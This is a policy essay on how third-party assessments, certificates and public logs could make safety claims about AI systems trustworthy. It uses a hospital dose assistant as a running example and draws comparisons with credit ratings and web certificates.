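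Many American states now let a reader sue an assessor for carelessness if the assessor knew that the reader, or a limited group including the reader, would rely on the report for a particular purpose. English courts take a broadly similar approach. The hospital with the ward assistant would probably have a weak claim, because the assessor wrote its letter for the developer and a vendor then used it to sell another product. The claim would be stronger if the assessor had stated in the letter that it was for hospitals deciding whether to buy the ward assistant.

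Making assessors liable to everyone who relies on their reviews would be expensive. Suppose an assessor charges $100,000 for a review, and 50 hospitals rely on it, each of which could lose $10 million. The assessor could then owe up to $500 million. If there is a 1% chance that it makes a careless mistake and has to pay the full amount, its expected cost is $5 million, or $100,000 per hospital. Each hospital could have bought its own review for that amount, though under this arrangement it would also be compensated if things went wrong. Many assessors would refuse the work, as rating agencies did when Congress made them liable as experts. Capping damages, or limiting liability to named buyers and uses, would preserve some of the incentive to be careful at a cost assessors could afford.

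The law can also change how much a certificate helps the developer. Someone suing for negligence normally has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Under a presumption of due care, a court would assume that a certified developer had been careful unless the injured person proved otherwise. California's SB 813 would have gone further and shielded developers from liability if they met an accredited private body's standards. It failed this session, according to AI Frontiers. In Connecticut's pilot, certification will help a company in court but not shield it entirely.

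Such protection gives developers a reason to submit to checks they might otherwise avoid. But it could also recreate regulatory reliance, the problem that made high credit ratings valuable even when they were wrong. Suppose a developer expects to pay $40 million in damages, and a certificate from any licensed verifier would halve that. A strict verifier would require $15 million of safety work, while a lenient one would require none. The strict certificate would then save the developer $5 million, and the lenient one $20 million. If the developer considered only these costs, it would choose the lenient verifier, even if everyone in the industry knew its certificates meant little.

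The safety work might also prevent accidents, which would make the strict verifier more attractive, but the presumption reduces that benefit because the developer would pay for fewer accidents. A legislature could weaken the incentive by limiting the presumption to the exact version and risks that the verifier tested and withdrawing it if the verifier skipped the tests. Courts would then have to examine the verifier's work, which would be slower but would give injured people a way to challenge a worthless certificate.

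### Rules for certifiers and quarterly tests

Standards bodies have already answered some of the accord's open questions for one kind of AI certificate. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies' AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. It adds to the general rules for certification bodies, which forbid them to consult on management systems. Auditors must be competent in AI as well as in auditing. National accreditation bodies can check whether a certification body meets these requirements.

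These rules would catch an assessor that had helped design the controls it was checking, but the company still picks and pays its certifier. Accreditation also covers only specific work, so a body with accredited experts in management systems may be unable to test whether a model gives dangerous advice. DigiNotar's auditor was accredited too, and Dutch officials assumed it had checked more than it had.

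AIUC-1, the certificate for AI agents, comes closer to testing the product. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which also works on insurance for agents, developed it. Desai reports that AIUC and the accountants' body AICPA now offer AIUC-1 together with a SOC 2 examination. Technical testers examine the agent and repeat their tests every quarter.

Frequent testing is an advantage when products change quickly. Suppose a vendor changes its agent six times a year, at random times. With one test a year, a buyer who checks on a random day has about a 17% chance of finding that the current version is the one tested. With quarterly tests, the chance is about 52%. The vendor could close most of the remaining gap by ordering a new test after each major change, without waiting for the next quarter.

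## Which safeguards from the older systems would work for AI?

Quarterly testing is practical only if testers can repeat their tests quickly and cheaply. Similarly, browser makers can cut web certificate lifetimes to 47 days only because software can renew certificates automatically. If AI doesn't meet the condition that made a safeguard work in its original field, copying the safeguard may produce paperwork and little protection. The table shows whether AI meets that condition for each of seven safeguards.

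| Safeguard | What it depends on | Does AI meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Public logs | Somebody can recognise a wrong entry, as a site's owner can with certificates | For misquoted reports, yes. For false test results, no |
| Short validity | Renewal is cheap and automatic | For automated tests, yes. For expert reviews, no |
| Revocation | Software checks for withdrawals before anyone relies on the attestation | Rarely. A withdrawn letter stays in the purchasing file |
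| Removing official status | Regulators have another way to measure the risk | Only partly, but few rules depend on AI certificates yet |
| Buyers who can refuse an issuer | A few buyers act for many users, and a replacement issuer is available | Partly. Hospitals could buy jointly, but assessors are few |
| Independent repetition of a sample | A second party can measure the same thing soon afterwards | Yes, if the developer keeps the tested version and its answers |
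| Disclosure of failed or abandoned assessments | Somebody refuses results from assessments that nobody registered in advance | Not yet |

### Repeating tests and refusing assessors

Independent rechecking is the safeguard that would transfer best to AI. In Gujarat, college staff rechecked 20% of the assigned auditors' readings. AI answers are in one way easier to recheck than smoke, because they still exist afterwards. Suppose the developer recorded 50 of the 500 dose answers as accepted although the doctors had rejected them. Other doctors who reread 20 answers at random would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one of the 50. If only 10 answers were falsely recorded, the chance would be about a third. A small sample is therefore better at detecting widespread falsification than a few altered results.

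Rereading the answers can't show that they came from version 4.1, so the second team has to ask the model some of the questions again. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, accepts that outside assessments can help confirm safety claims "in appropriate contexts". But if developers choose those contexts, the checks are no longer a random sample.

Hospitals can hardly refuse a leading AI developer, but they could act as strong buyers by rejecting a careless assessor's letters. They could keep the AI system, provided another assessor can examine it. Similarly, when browser makers refused certificate authorities, websites got certificates elsewhere. A purchasing group for 50 hospitals could stop accepting new letters from a firm after a set date, as browsers did with Entrust. The group could use repeated tests to identify careless firms.

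### Expiry, withdrawal and official status

Short validity periods suit automated tests, which a developer can run on every version. Repeating a $100,000 expert review every 47 days would cost nearly $800,000 a year. It makes more sense for such a review to stay valid for a year unless the product changes in an important way before then.

Revoking an assessor's letter only works if someone or something checks whether it is still valid. Nurses won't do this before asking the ward assistant about a dose, but the vendor's software could check every morning. The hospital would have to decide in advance what to do if the assessor has withdrawn the letter or the status server doesn't answer. Most browsers carried on when they got no answer about a website's certificate, which made revocation easy to defeat. But switching off the assistant could also be dangerous if staff depend on it. Having a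 pharmacist confirm every dose in the meantime is probably the best compromise.

Withholding official status from AI certificates now would be easier than removing it later, as Congress tried to do with credit ratings. But a hospital may want a certificate for its lawyers even if no statute mentions one. Brundage and colleagues point out that standards of care for AI are unsettled, and that an audit can help a company show it acted reasonably. However, the hospital might get this benefit even from a certificate that doesn't cover its product. Courts could prevent this by asking whether the evidence applied to the version in use.

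### Assessments that nobody hears about

Failed assessments are easy to hide. Sellers of securities kept unwelcome ratings to themselves, and GCC High's assessors reportedly shared their doubts only in private. Medical research made progress when leading journals became gatekeepers. Since 2005, they have refused to publish clinical trials unless the researchers registered them before enrolling patients.

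The hospitals' purchasing group could act as a gatekeeper for AI by accepting an assessor's letter only if the assessor had publicly registered the job at the start. The assessor has to register before either side knows the result, because an assessor that hopes for more work from the developer won't want to announce a failure.

### Who would notice a false claim?

A public log is useful only if somebody can recognise a wrong entry. When Symantec issued a certificate for google.com, Google knew at once that it hadn't asked for one. Nobody is in that position for a claim such as "this model does not recommend dangerous doses". The developer knows most about the model but gains from the claim. Doctors see individual answers, and one dangerous answer doesn't disprove an advertised success rate of 96%.

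Suppose the advertised failure rate is 4% but the true rate is 10%. A ward that tracks 50 answers would expect five bad ones. Even at the advertised rate, it would see five or more about one time in 20, so staff might attribute them to bad luck. If 50 hospitals pooled 2,500 answers, they would find about 250 bad ones instead of the 100 expected at the advertised rate, and luck could not explain the difference.

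The hospitals would need somewhere to send their reports. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. They found that researchers often didn't know where to report a flaw, and that organisations rarely passed reports on. Most systems asked only for the model's name or left other details to free text, so a report might not identify the version. Longpre and colleagues built a form that can send one report to several developers, coordinators and incident databases. Somebody would still have to add up the reports and compare the total with the advertised rate.

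An assessor could watch for misuse of its own name. If vendors had to publish their answers to safety questionnaires, the assessor in the hospital's case could search for its name, find the claim "independently tested" and object. The British testing firm Metrix NDT did something similar when a scanner company overstated its work. An assessor knows which tests it ran, so it is AI's closest equivalent to a domain's owner. But it would catch only misquotations of its work, not false results that it had itself accepted as correct.

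Public bodies are the best candidates for checking the results themselves. Government testers from nine countries and the European Union cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which published guidance for outside evaluators in July (*NAAIMES Best Practice Document*, 2026). Its members could retest a few of the most important claims each year. The network concentrates on advanced AI capabilities, so a medicines regulator might be a better choice for claims about doses.

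Competitors also have a motive to disprove one another's claims. Their word is suspect, but others can check it by repeating the test. Independent researchers may need legal protection to test systems. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a workshop where participants discussed this need. In the keynote, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence criticised the standard practice in which companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

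Some claims are easier to check because a second party records the same events. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives the invented example of a firm whose AI agent emails documents. The firm states that a person approves every external email. Zhao narrows this claim to emails with attachments in March, under one version of the firm's policy, and names three logs, written by the agent, the permission server and the mail gateway.

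In Zhao's example, one email went out after a user confirmed it in the chat window, but the permission server logged no approval for it. If that log is complete, this one email contradicts the claim that the server approved every email. To support the claim, an auditor would have to match every email to an approval. If a necessary log is missing and no violation has been found, the claim is undecidable.

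The hospital could likewise use the pharmacy's records to check the claim that "a pharmacist approves every dose the assistant suggests". It couldn't use records to check the claim that "the assistant would never suggest a dangerous dose", because logs only cover questions people have asked.

### A public log for any signed statement

Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, describe a way to extend public logs from web certificates to signed statements of any kind. The design is called SCITT, for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published it on its standards track in June. (Birkholz also worked on the passport and background-check patterns.)

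An issuer signs a statement about a product, such as a component list or an audit report, and submits it to a log. The log's operator checks the signature and applies a registration policy, which can be as loose as accepting every authenticated submission. The operator then adds the statement to the log, which nobody can alter without being detected, and returns a receipt that anyone can check without contacting the log. Birkholz and colleagues compare registration to notarisation.

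In SCITT, the operator doesn't need to read a statement to register it, and the issuer can encrypt the statement or register only its fingerprint. Issuers can therefore register sensitive test results without disclosing them, but a false statement gets the same receipt as a true one. The IETF specification warns that registering a statement "only proves it was produced by an Issuer". *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (2026), which proposes records that outsiders can dispute, notes that SCITT leaves the meaning of statements to the systems that use it.

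In the hospital's case, the developer could register its system card, the assessor its letter and an outside laboratory a contrary result. Nobody could later replace these records without detection. But each issuer chooses how to identify the product, so a search could miss a contrary result filed under a different name. Issuers can also leave unfavourable statements out of the log. The IETF advises relying parties to reject statements that have no receipt. Doing so would stop a vendor from using an unregistered letter, but it wouldn't reveal a failure that nobody had registered.

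Receipts could also help launder a claim. A salesperson could truthfully write "safety report registered in a public log", and a purchasing officer might mistake registration for approval, as American insurance regulators did with rating agencies.

### Evidence for a named reader and purpose

In September, Li and Xia (2026) published a more detailed proposal in *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries*. They consider a company whose AI agent renews a cloud service. The cloud provider receives a valid request but can't see what an employee told the agent to do. The company can supply the agent's log, but the provider would then be relying on the company's own evidence for its claim.

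Li and Xia would put the evidence in a digital "envelope" that names the relying party and the purpose for which it will use the evidence. Several parties add signed statements, and none can overwrite another's. Statements have an expiry time where one applies, and anything shown to the relying party comes with a list of what the issuer left out. Anyone with standing to dispute a statement can file a challenge, which stays beside the original. The relying party then marks the claim as verified for its purpose, rejected or uncertain, or escalates it to whoever settles disputes.

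The paper uses "evidence laundering" for the way a correctly signed envelope can make false evidence look sound. To prevent this, it requires support beyond the producer's signature, such as the other party's records or an outside assessment that states its limits. This is the right requirement, but somebody still has to produce that independent evidence for claims about a model's behaviour.

Li and Xia have no prototype or measurements, and they designed the envelope for single actions by AI agents, not for test results. Still, naming the intended reader and purpose in the assessor's letter would have helped the hospital. If the letter had said it was for the developer's board to use in reviewing its testing process, the vendor could hardly have presented it as proof that the ward assistant was safe.

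### A sample record for the ward assistant

A useful record for buyers could be much simpler. *Audit Cards* (2025) recommends that evaluators report how they were chosen and paid, what access they had, and what would make their results obsolete. The example below applies this advice to the ward assistant, with invented dates and terms.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Doctors accepted 480 of 500 answers about medicine doses |
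| Exact version tested | Version 4.1, with the file's fingerprint and system prompt attached; no tools |
| Product on offer | Ward assistant running version 4.3, with access to patient records |
| Tests run | 500 written questions, asked once, 2–6 November 2026. Doctors rejected 20 answers, 14 of them about children |
| Tests not run | Any dose test of version 4.3, or of any version with patient records |
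| Who chose the tests | The developer's safety team |
| Who paid | The developer, for both the tests and the assessor's review |
| Who repeated them | Nobody. The assessor read the system card and interviewed two people |
| Other assessments started | None |
| Intended reader and purpose | Hospitals deciding what further tests to request |
| Expiry | 6 May 2027 |
| Events that void it | A new model version, further training, a new tool or data source, or a changed system prompt |
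| Original evidence | Links to the questions, answers and grades, open to buyers who agree to keep them confidential |
| Challenges | A contact at the purchasing group, and a public list of disputes |

This record includes something that each document in the opening example left out. It lists the failures on children with the tests, which the system card omitted, and it states who chose the questions, which the assessor's letter didn't mention. The vendor would have had to attach the record to its questionnaire instead of writing "yes", and the hospital would have seen that nobody had repeated the tests. A purchasing officer could compare the version tested with the product on offer and see that the record was void for the ward assistant. The hospital could also have followed the links back to the test.

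The hospital could require later documents to link to the record instead of describing it, so that these details don't disappear again. The LaunderBench experiment suggests this would help, since far fewer answers overstated a claim when the summary came with the first model's verdict.

Standard templates don't yet require this much. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft from NIST, the US standards agency, makes information about outside evaluations optional. The only required field in its basic template for models identifies the model, so a developer could conform without reporting any tests. The draft doesn't cover whole systems, because NIST considers documentation practices for them less mature. The ward assistant's access to patient records could therefore go unmentioned.

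In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) scored developers' public documentation for AI models and found the largest gaps in safety-critical categories, including deception, hallucinations and child safety.

Software could apply some of the voiding rules automatically. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Xiaofei Zhao proposes linking each safety score to the tested file's fingerprint, the test conditions and the original logs. Software would work out new scores when developers combine parts. Under one possible rule, a pair of models that vote on an answer would get the lower of their two scores, such as 0.6 for models scoring 0.8 and 0.6.

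That seemingly cautious rule can fail when parts interact, as they do when a chat model gets a browser. Adding a tool should therefore void the old result instead of just lowering the score.

### Would strict records do more harm than good?

Small developers could reasonably object to the cost. An honest developer that lists the many tests it did not run may also look less safe than a less honest rival that supplies a vague record. Brundage and colleagues warn that if only some companies undergo audits, the responsible ones may be at a disadvantage because they bear the cost. Li and Xia add that those who pay to produce evidence may not be the ones who benefit from it right away.

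A small vendor could save money by linking to the model developer's record and testing only its own changes. Buyers could also share the cost of repeating tests. For example, $100,000 split among 50 hospitals is $2,000 each. Sharing costs wouldn't help a vendor with one customer, so buyers shouldn't demand the full record for low-risk products such as meeting schedulers.

Secrecy is sometimes justified. Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold details of how people might use AI in chemical or biological attacks. A record can omit dangerous questions and answers and still identify the version and who chose, paid for and repeated the tests. But a list of tests not run could show attackers where to look for weaknesses. For dangerous abilities, the developer could give that list to a government institute and state publicly that it has done so, though ordinary dose tests don't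 need this protection.

Too many warnings could also make the records useless. A hospital with 60 AI products that each change six times a year would receive 360 notices a year, or about one a day, and staff would soon ignore them. Amironesei and Dunietz warn that unnecessary information can make it harder for readers to find what they need. Software could process most notices and alert a person only when a change voids a claim the hospital relies on. The list of tests not run should cover only the hospital's intended use, because a full list would be endless.

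The most serious objection is that strict rules could end useful sharing. Rating agencies pulled back when Congress made them liable as experts, and developers might run fewer tests if they had to disclose every failure. Assessors might stop writing letters that others could misuse. Developers should therefore be allowed to experiment privately and be required to register only the assessments they intend to show outsiders. Developers could still practise for a registered assessment, but assessors can limit this by keeping their questions secret.

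Expired records should also remain available. The result for version 4.1 may still be the best evidence anyone has about version 4.3. The hospital would be foolish to ignore 14 failures on children just because the record had expired, but it shouldn't list version 4.3 as tested.
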